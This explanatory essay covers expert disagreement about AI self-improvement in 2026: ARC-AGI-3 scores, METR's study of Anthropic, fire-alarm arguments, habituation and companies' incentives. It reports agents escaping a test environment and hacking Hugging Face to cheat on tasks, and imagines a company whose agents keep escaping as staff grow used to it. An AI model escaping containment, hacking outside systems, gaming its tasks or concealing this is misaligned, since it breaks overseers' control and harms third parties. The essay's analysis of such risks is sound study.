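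The gap grows faster when people disagree about the likelihood ratio. The believer might think a high score has a 60% chance of appearing if the start is near and a 20% chance if it is far off. The skeptic accepts the 60%, but thinks companies train so hard for benchmarks that the score would have a 50% chance of appearing even if the start is far off. Her ratio is only 1.2, so she moves from 10% to about 12%, which leaves her 70 points below the believer.

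Her estimate could even fall. If she expected a truly general AI to pass a test under any conditions, and the model passed only with software its maker had designed, she might think that result half as likely if the start were near as if it were not. Her estimate would then drop from 10% to about 5%.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Something similar happened in September 2026, in a dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at any kind of mental work. That spring, the ARC Prize Foundation had released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the top models scored below 1%. François Chollet, the researcher behind the test, said any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI.

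A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how efficiently it plays. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

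When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. Memory mattered far more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when reasoning effort was set to "none."

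OpenAI had already made a good case for using the two settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, which would make a person play badly too. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record got long. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

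ARC Prize imposed its restriction because a common interface makes models comparable, and because a general system shouldn't need people to build it a special tool for each task. The Decoder reports that before the launch, a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The objection to special tools is weaker for OpenAI's harness, which uses general memory features that any developer can call. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

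Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. With memory features, the comparison would be 99.9% with roughly 30%, an estimate for Sol that Hacker News commenter intenex quotes from the published scorecard. Either way, Astra was far better at these games. But TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, so a near-perfect result did not require Astra.

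OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew a conclusion that went well beyond the games. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and thought people might eventually date its arrival to Astra. Days later, according to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. But Huang had already said so by the time Semafor covered the new test, when every leading model was failing it, so Astra's score can't have had much to do with his conclusion.

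ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This is compatible with Chollet's view of the test as a warning. Almost any AGI would pass, so failing is strong evidence that a system is not AGI, but a narrower system might also pass.

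The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, also accepted that the advance looked real. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) argued that nobody knew how robust the new ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people were mistaking high benchmark scores for flexibility. Astra had played the games by writing itself compact symbolic descriptions of them. Marcus, who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily vindicating." He and OpenAI each saw the same test as support for their own position.

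Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of switching to a harder standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but in this dispute he pointed to ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Forrester can fairly ask which standard Marcus means. But Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to dismiss Astra.

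Results on other tests were much less dramatic. TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on the general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at the launch. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

Someone could reject Brockman's claim and still think a crunch period was close. Walsh expected Astra to fail at things an eight-year-old finds trivial, but an AI with that limitation might still be able to automate most AI research.

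### Reactions to METR's study of Anthropic

In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding was much more relevant to AI research, but it divided people just as sharply. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill.

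Some experts think the next doubling could come sooner. Their best argument is that this one happened while people were still directing the research, better models should help more, and METR found no clear bottleneck ahead. The finding also surprised METR's own team, so it was hard to dismiss as wishful thinking by people who expect advanced AI soon.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI and was giving his own views, accepted the finding but distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railroads carried the equipment for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball thought METR had found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, because METR had measured progress on well-specified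 tasks and he suspected that people usually specified them.

METR's other conclusions support Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish says METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But the distinction describes the present better than it predicts the future. If strong recursion were a year away, weak recursion would probably look much as it did at Anthropic, but AI might also have doubled the pace by 2026 if strong recursion were ten years away. The likelihood ratio depends on how surprising the doubling would be in the second case, and history offers little help in estimating that.

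Much of Ball's disagreement with the more alarmed readers was about what to do, since he also thought weak recursion could bring greater risks and faster progress than ever over the next year or so. He supported placing outside evaluators in the companies, audits and disclosure of worrying incidents. He opposed a ban on using AI to improve AI, because companies also rely on AI for safety research and it could speed up medicine.

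The mathematics of feedback loops is another reason experts may read the same doubling differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth toward a vertical asymptote, where it becomes infinite by a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. If one generation of models takes 12 months to build, the next six, the next three, and so on, an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. But if a training run can't take less than three months, only four fit, followed by four more each year. Growth would then not become infinite on any date, though it could still be extremely fast, and could keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger gain.

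Other critics doubted how much METR had established, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who both posted in a personal capacity. One complaint was that Anthropic had redacted so much that the public report lacked rigor. Outsiders who can't tell whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly have good reason to change their views less than METR's own staff did.

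Critics also argued that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute. But as Ball noted, companies also use computing power to run agents that write code, design experiments and produce training data, and they had increased that use enormously since METR's baseline period.

This objection doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the speed-up, because the money is spent on agents. It casts more doubt on whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose Halden, the invented company, spends $1 billion a year on agents to double its pace. If doubling it again costs $10 billion, and the doubling after that costs $100 billion, the acceleration ends when Halden can't afford the next doubling. If research makes the agents ten times cheaper in the meantime, the second doubling costs no more than the first.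 Anthropic's records on the cost of agents' work would help show which case is closer to the truth.

Even a single group of reviewers can reach both an alarming and a reassuring conclusion from the same evidence, and reporting only one of them would be misleading. The METR reviewers who thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning line also agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

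### What people at rival companies could say together

In late September, some of the people closest to the evidence published a joint paper. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they warned that AI able to automate its own improvement could set off an intelligence explosion. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances would take weeks. They estimated that once AI reached expert level at research and development, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

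Pachocki and Clark left open whether this would happen. Limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Both could see far more of their own companies' work than outsiders, so redacted data can't explain all of the uncertainty.

The authors could still agree on requests to governments. They asked for more visibility into automated AI research, mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause or slow the acceleration if needed. People can support measures like these without agreeing on the probability of an explosion. If reporting does one unit of harm and would prevent 100 units in an explosion, it is worth doing at any probability above 1%. A pause that does 40 units of harm and would prevent the same 100 is worth it only above 40%. The skeptic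 at 25% and the believer at 82% would both want the reporting, but only the believer would want to pause now. The paper asks for the ability to pause, which lets them postpone that disagreement.

### How far apart expert panels are

Surveys show how much forecasts depend on wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The questions are close to equivalent, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart. An official who treated one of these dates as "the expert view" would be letting the choice of question determine policy.

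Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Todd found that forecasters kept underestimating progress afterward.

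This record is a reason to discount the slowest forecasts. It is weaker evidence about a crunch period, because a forecaster can underestimate how well AI will do in mathematics contests and still be right that research as a whole is hard to automate.

### What has narrowed disputes

The mathematics olympiad also shows how stating predictions in advance can help. In 2021 and 2022, Paul Christiano, who expected AI to develop fairly gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt jumps, compared forecasts. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. After AI won gold, an observer who had been evenly divided between their views had reason to favor Yudkowsky's by at least two to one. That shift is modest, but because both forecasts were on record, neither man could claim afterward that his theory had predicted the result.

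Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop gradually and that people could make it safe. His warning should therefore carry more weight than the same warning from someone who has always given it.

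Researchers who disagree can also analyze the evidence together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In 2023 they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner. Happiness kept rising with income for most people but leveled off for roughly the unhappiest fifth, which explained both earlier findings.

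The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Kahneman and Killingsworth had data that could answer their question, whereas this group was arguing mostly about events decades away. Shorter-term questions about AI research should be easier to settle, if the companies release the data.

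A shared test helps only if people agree on its conditions first. ARC Prize and OpenAI used the same games and still argued about what a model should be allowed to remember. Marcus and Brundage's bet is more demanding, but it covers general abilities, not the pace of AI research.

Readers of METR's study could agree now on a test of how fast Anthropic's models will improve. Someone who expects the acceleration to compound might give a 60% chance that the models will be improving at more than three times the old rate by November 2027, while someone who expects the gain to level off might give 15%. If the models did improve that fast, a person who had thought the two views equally likely should then give compounding an 80% chance. The readers would have to agree on the index, the baseline and the choice of models beforehand, since each of these can change the estimate.

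## The argument that no clear alarm will come, and how people get used to change

People who agree on a test in advance may still disagree about what the result means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, went further in a 2017 essay. He argued that there would never be a "fire alarm" for AI, meaning a result that convinces everyone human-level AI is close while there is still time to do much about it.

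### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument begins with real fire alarms. Most of them go off when nothing is burning, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people leave a building when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. Yudkowsky explains that everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish for leaving.

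He then claims that people mistake this worry for doubt about the danger, and he offers a test. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. If acting would feel much easier once everyone else also believed 50% and agreed on what to do at that probability, then uncertainty about the date isn't what is stopping you, because the probability hasn't changed. The test isn't conclusive, because acting together is also more effective. A company that slows down alone may achieve nothing, so its leaders could have good reasons to wait for others even if they felt no embarrassment.

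The next premise is that every sign will be open to dispute. When a machine does something impressive, people learn about the machine, but they also learn that the task was easier than they thought. Yudkowsky believed that Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion mostly taught people about chess. He took AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go in 2016, more seriously because its methods were more general. But he didn't know whether it meant human-level AI was ten years away, and thought nobody else did either.

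Yudkowsky also did not expect researchers' own experience to warn them. Companies pay their best people to work on whatever is still difficult, so the job feels difficult however capable the tools become. Researchers outside the leading project also can't see the latest ideas, so they will overestimate how much is missing. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that had called human-level AI distant to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers, such as a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that most confident predictions of distant dates were not based on a real model of progress.

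If all of this is right, people who plan to act once the signs are clear will act too late. The most important claim, that every sign will be disputable, is also the hardest to defend, because a single early and convincing sign would refute it. The sign Cotra suggested, a company noticing that it is making discoveries faster, might be convincing, but she expected it to come very late.

### The smoke-filled room

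Yudkowsky's evidence about social pressure comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out questionnaires, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

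If each of the three students in a group had been 75% likely to report the smoke, whatever the others did, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Grace (2021), who works at the research group AI Impacts, points out in *Beyond fire alarms* that the students who stayed said they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or smog. They did not say they were hiding their fear. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Being around calm people may therefore affect how someone interprets a sign, as well as whether they act on it. At Halden, the invented company,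 the head of research who attributed a doubling to new chips could have been sincere and still have read the log differently if her colleagues had looked worried.

The experiment is a limited guide to real danger. There was no fire, so the students who stayed put were correct. Grace also notes that a group's caution about sounding the alarm may be sensible, since three people who each doubt that the smoke means fire have more to go on than one. In real public conflicts, bystanders often act. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was most likely when more people were present. The results probably differ because a fight is obvious to everyone watching, whereas smoke might be steam. Most of the evidence about AI research in 2026 was ambiguous, like the smoke, because it came from redacted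 reports and disputed benchmarks.

### Acting without an alarm

Grace doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even after a smoke alarm rang. She thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who haven't seen the fire, they make an unbearable noise, and in places like dormitories they come with someone in authority who will be angry if you stay. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgment.

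In her account, people can respond to a danger without a single moment when everyone becomes convinced. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, someone gets up to look, and concern grows or fades from there. The first person to leave risks embarrassment and makes leaving easier for the second. She cites damage to the ozone layer and early genetic engineering as risks that a few scientists worried about before others joined them.

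She also suspects that the fear of looking frightened is only one case of a general dislike of standing out. Most people would find it awkward to get up and leave a silent room even if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Social pressure can therefore suppress doubts about AI as well as alarm. In an office where everyone expects an intelligence explosion, the person who keeps quiet may be the one who doubts it.

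The disputes of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. When GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped, experts argued about what the result meant, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But after METR's finding about Anthropic, a worried official could cite an outside group's estimate instead of her own unease, which is one of the ways Grace thinks alarms help.

The two disagree more about the mechanism than the outcome. Grace admitted that the gradual process did not look "obviously up to the challenge," and suspected that people would coordinate too late on AI. She advised building alarms, since fire alarms are also things that people designed and agreed to obey. That means choosing a measurable result and a response to it in advance, and getting people with authority to accept both. Someone who writes a policy years before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and those who follow it later can say they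 are only following the rules.

### Whether a missing warning means too little measurement

Another reply is that gradual progress will make the danger plain, because weaker systems would cause smaller accidents first and people would learn from them. Narayanan gives the fullest version of this argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Cotra. He argued that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this limits how fast it can improve. He expected its effects on the world to spread over decades, whatever happened inside AI companies. If no early warning came, he said, the most likely reason would be that "we weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement."

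He gave cybersecurity as an example. The US defense research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, ending in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended one another. It showed how attack and defense compared under realistic conditions, but as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it. Without such contests, people could easily miss a shift in favor of attackers.

Narayanan had three reasons to expect continuous progress in AI. He thought progress was continuous by default, and that people could make it more so by structuring research well. He also said that without continuity, the case for costly precautions starts to resemble the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow without warning. This last point is a fair objection to some policies, but it isn't evidence that progress will be continuous, because progress could be abrupt even if that made good policy impossible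 to justify in advance.

Cotra worried mainly that companies would use AI almost entirely for further AI research, so that the outside world would see few effects until the systems were extremely capable. She asked Narayanan to imagine having full access to the companies' records and finding that AI systems were rapidly taking on decisions across many areas, acting as team leads, handling purchases and moving large amounts of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views, and he supported the transparency needed to find it.

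By August 2026, part of that description had come true at Anthropic, where Claude was leading about a quarter of the research work. But people still supervised Claude, and the company's automation index did not cover purchasing or finance. Someone using Narayanan's test should have become more worried, but should not have concluded that the test had been met.

The METR assessment supports him on the value of measurement, since METR looked closely and found a speed-up that its own team had not expected. But there were problems besides too little measurement. Anthropic already had an estimate in August, but its public report gave a weaker warning than its private one. When METR published a clearer warning in November, experts disagreed about what it meant. More measurement can't settle such a dispute unless people have said beforehand which results would change their minds.

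Narayanan expects gradual progress, but he was willing to name a result that should trigger drastic action. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would give warning well before that point, and he preferred controls on the materials. But if the evidence was compelling and openly available models were not just as capable, he could see "some version of a pause being warranted."

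### How people get used to change

Gradual progress gives more warnings than a sudden jump, but each one is less striking, and people may get used to the change. This differs from the problem in the smoke-filled room, because it can happen to a person who is alone and has no fear of embarrassment.

One example is the habit of no longer saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky defended part of this habit. Suppose people think 100 tasks are equally hard, but 20 of them are much easier than they look. Machines will probably do those 20 first, so after each early success it is reasonable to conclude that the task was easy. This reasoning gets weaker as machines do more of the tasks. Once they have done 90, most of those can't have been easy exceptions, and someone who still explains away each success separately has missed the overall pattern.

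In her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more dangerous form of habituation, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage to the booster rockets' seals that the design did not allow for. The shuttles kept coming back safely, so engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and each decision to fly seemed reasonable because it resembled the one before. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger*, and the seven people on board died.

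Staff at Halden could get used to escapes in the same way, even as they become more frequent. In May, one of the company's agents escapes from a test environment, and the company stops all testing for a week. Nobody finds any damage. After another escape in July, it stops testing for a day. By October the staff have a form for reporting escapes, and someone files three in a week without telling the chief executive.

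*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast people's sense of normal weather can shift, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted how many posts in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared the week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Unusual temperatures led to more posts about the weather, but after about five years of similar temperatures, people no longer found them worth mentioning. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of the previous two to eight years, especially the most recent of those years.

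People could have stopped commenting on the weather because they had adapted, perhaps by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had stopped commenting on the weather without coping with it any better. The study measures what people post, which is only a rough guide to what they believe or what policies they would support.

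The researchers applied this moving baseline to a high-emissions forecast for the rest of the century. The country got much hotter in the forecast, but a typical year was only slightly warmer than people would have expected, and 26% of years would have seemed cooler than normal. Baselines also shift when things improve. Axios' *"Shifting baselines" are changing what normal means* (2021) notes that New York's 437 murders in 2020 were a 40% rise from the year before, but would have counted as a decline as recently as 2011.

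A moving baseline hides steady AI progress in the same way. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Someone who compares each new model with last year's best will see the same eightfold gain every time, whether task length rises from ten minutes to 80 or from five hours to a full 40-hour working week. The second gain matters much more to a research company but is no more surprising.

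Even a real acceleration can come to seem normal. Suppose a capability index has been gaining 15 points a year and starts gaining 30, and an observer compares each year's gain with the average of the previous three. The first fast year exceeds that average by 15 points, the second by ten and the third by five. The fourth only matches it, although progress is still twice as fast as it used to be. People would stay alert through a year-long crunch period if their attention to AI faded as slowly as their attention to the weather, but new models arrive every few months, so the novelty could wear off much sooner.

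There may be ways to make slow change easier to see. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues found that people perceived more change when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed the temperatures. A yes-or-no question such as "Did a person review this code before the company used it?" might work similarly for AI research.

### Google's AI-written code

Google reports that the share of its new code written by AI rose from about 25% to 50% to 75% in about 18 months. Both increases were about 25 percentage points, but they were not equally important. The table applies the earlier bottleneck formula to these shares, with the unrealistic assumptions that writing code is the whole job and that AI's part takes no time.

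| AI's share | Share left to people | Reduction in people's share from the previous step | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 75% | One quarter | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | One third | 2 |
| 75% | 25% | One half | 4 |
| 100% | 0% | All of it | No limit |

On this measure, the last step would matter most, but it would look like another rise of the usual size. Someone who had watched the share go from 25% to 50% without an obvious disaster would have little reason to be alarmed at 75%, and might not be alarmed at 100% either.

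Research involves much more than writing code, so none of these steps shows that Google's research sped up by the factor in the table. If people still choose the projects, review the code and wait for experiments, research might speed up only modestly even when AI writes 100% of the code. So none of the three steps was clearly the one to be alarmed by. A better alarm would be the point where AI both writes and reviews most of the code, which is the measure Cotra prefers. The best time to choose that point would have been at 25%, before anyone had become used to 50%.

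### Whether the summer of 2026 was an alarm

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the incident was materially different from earlier ones and frightened some of the smartest people in the industry. He also attributes the calls for restraint to an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research that could aid in making bioweapons, and to the cumulative effect of more warnings and more people using AI themselves.

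Public positions changed quickly once someone prominent spoke out. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed him. On September 12, Amodei called for deliberately slowing improvement in the best models. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours.

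This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's prediction that the heads of major AI research groups would keep dismissing such fears in public right up to the end. It looks more like Grace's account, in which each person who leaves the room makes it easier for the next to leave. The essay also came about two months after the hack, and two months would be a sixth of a year-long crunch period.

Not everyone changed their views. Naam published his case against an intelligence explosion the same month, and in November Ball still opposed a ban on using AI to improve AI. Both positions were consistent with the hack, which was mainly evidence about control. Agents that escape and conceal what they are doing are evidence that a company can lose control of its systems, but much weaker evidence about how fast its research is going. None of the causes Martin lists was a measurement of research speed either.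 The public could have become alarmed in September even if AI had not sped up research at all. METR's November assessment, which gave direct evidence that it had, got a much more divided response.

The change in what company leaders said lasted longer than a news cycle, and some of it was costly. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. METR found no sign that Anthropic's pace had dropped by October. Anthropic finished training another model in September or October and sold shares to the public in November. That doesn't show that Amodei had changed his mind, since he could have wanted every company to slow down and still been unwilling to go first. Martin thinks the companies see the situation as this kind of prisoner's dilemma. Either way, by September embarrassment was no longer the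 main obstacle, at least for the people running the leading companies.

A few months is too short to tell whether people are getting used to incidents like the one in July. Researchers could copy the weather study by counting the posts and news stories about each new escape and checking whether equally serious escapes get less attention over time.

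## Reasons for companies and states to exaggerate or to deny

By autumn 2026, leaders of several AI companies were saying publicly that AI had begun to help build its successors. The value of such a statement as evidence depends partly on what the speaker gains by making it. A company can benefit from sounding close to self-improving AI to one audience and far from it to another.

### What each audience rewards

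Investors pay for expected growth, and AI that improves itself could produce a lot of it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also found that the prospectus mentions existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, only briefly, and he thought Anthropic was playing down a danger that its core plan might cause.

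Recruits often want to work where the biggest advances are happening, which gives companies another reason to say they are close to one. Customers also want a capable product, but a bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its systems does not want to hear that the developer might lose control of it.

A company usually gains by understating to regulators how close it is to AI that can improve itself, because saying that this is imminent invites restrictions. But it may exaggerate if it expects rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, or if it wants faster approval for data centers and argues that the country is in a race with others.

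Boasting could discourage a weak rival, but it is risky because it could make a strong one hurry. Anthropic cited this risk when it redacted METR's report. Foreign governments might buy from a company that sounds far ahead, or they might spy on it.

Other participants have mixed incentives as well.

| Actor | Reason to exaggerate | Reason to deny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI company | Higher share price, easier hiring | Less regulation, less imitation |
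| AI company that is behind | Reassuring investors about its spending | Avoiding a slowdown before it catches up |
| Chipmaker | More orders | Avoiding export controls and limits on training |
| AI company employee | More valuable shares, more important-seeming work | Protecting a job and shares from a slowdown |
| AI safety group | Donations and attention | Keeping access to companies, not looking alarmist |
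| Well-known skeptic | Credit for changing sides early | Protecting a reputation built on doubt |
| Government that is ahead | Support for spending, deterring rivals | Protecting investment, hiding military uses |
| Government that is behind | Support for a larger national program | Not admitting that it is losing |

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want the same thing, as when one hiker tells another which path is flooded. But a company that wants its share price to rise may claim that its research is accelerating whether or not it is.

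A costly signal is an action that would cost much more if the claim behind it were false. For example, a long warranty is cheap for a company that makes reliable washing machines and ruinous for one that makes bad ones. Penalties for lying can have a similar effect. Leaving conscience aside, a false claim pays when

G > q × L

where G is the gain from being believed, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose Halden would gain $1 billion from a false claim and lose $5 billion if someone exposed it. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $500 million, so lying pays. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, and it doesn't. Vague claims keep q low, because it is hard to prove that a company was not "starting" to improve itself.

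Suppose 90% of companies with accelerating research would claim in an interview that it was accelerating, as would 75% of other companies. By Bayes' rule, a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's research was accelerating should raise that only to about 55% after hearing the claim. If the figures for a legal filing were 60% and 10%, the same listener should move from 50% to about 86%.

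As evidence that research has sped up, the main kinds of statement rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. An interview or promotional video. The speaker can stay vague and rarely pays for being wrong.
2. An earnings call. Executives risk lawsuits if they misstate results, but US law gives listed companies considerable protection for forecasts that they label as forecasts.
3. A costly delay. A company that gives up revenue is probably worried about something, but it may be worried about controlling its models or about a faulty product. An announced delay also costs little until the company has actually waited.
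4. A legal filing with liability attached. The protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering, so Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that it had met its threshold deserves more weight than the same words in an interview. However, lawyers may prefer to disclose too many risks, since investors can sue over one that the company left out.
5. A specific admission that hurts the speaker with every audience that matters. These are rare, because most statements please someone.

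A company's spending can also be evidence of what it expects. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Paying for the commitments would take all of its revenue for about 12 years at that rate, so Anthropic must expect to grow enormously. But it might have made the same commitments if it expected huge demand from customers and no AI self-improvement.

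Even a very costly signal shows only what the speaker believes, and a sincere speaker can be wrong.

### What Google's leaders said in October

Google had been trying to catch up. In July, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that its models needed to improve at coding and that the next generation would require much larger base models, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap*. These admissions helped explain to investors why Google's parent company, Alphabet, was raising its planned spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so they may not have been as much against Google's interest as they look.

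According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill." He said this in a discussion of Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, so the remark was close to advertising.

Google's AI division, DeepMind, published a safety report on Argon at about the same time. In it, DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole and rated the risk as low for now. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) sets the two statements side by side and gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.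 DeepMind's index of 92 tests had been rising by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% in the rate was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power.

Brin and the safety report could both be right, since a model can help build its successor without making the work much faster. Each message also suited its audience. Brin was promoting a model, while the report had to support the case for releasing it. A month earlier, Representative Ro Khanna had announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, so a finding of little acceleration did not go against the company's interests. The report's overall rating was based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, who may have shared those interests. The report's figures are more useful because readers can compare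 them with those in the next report. For now, they don't show whether the work has accelerated.

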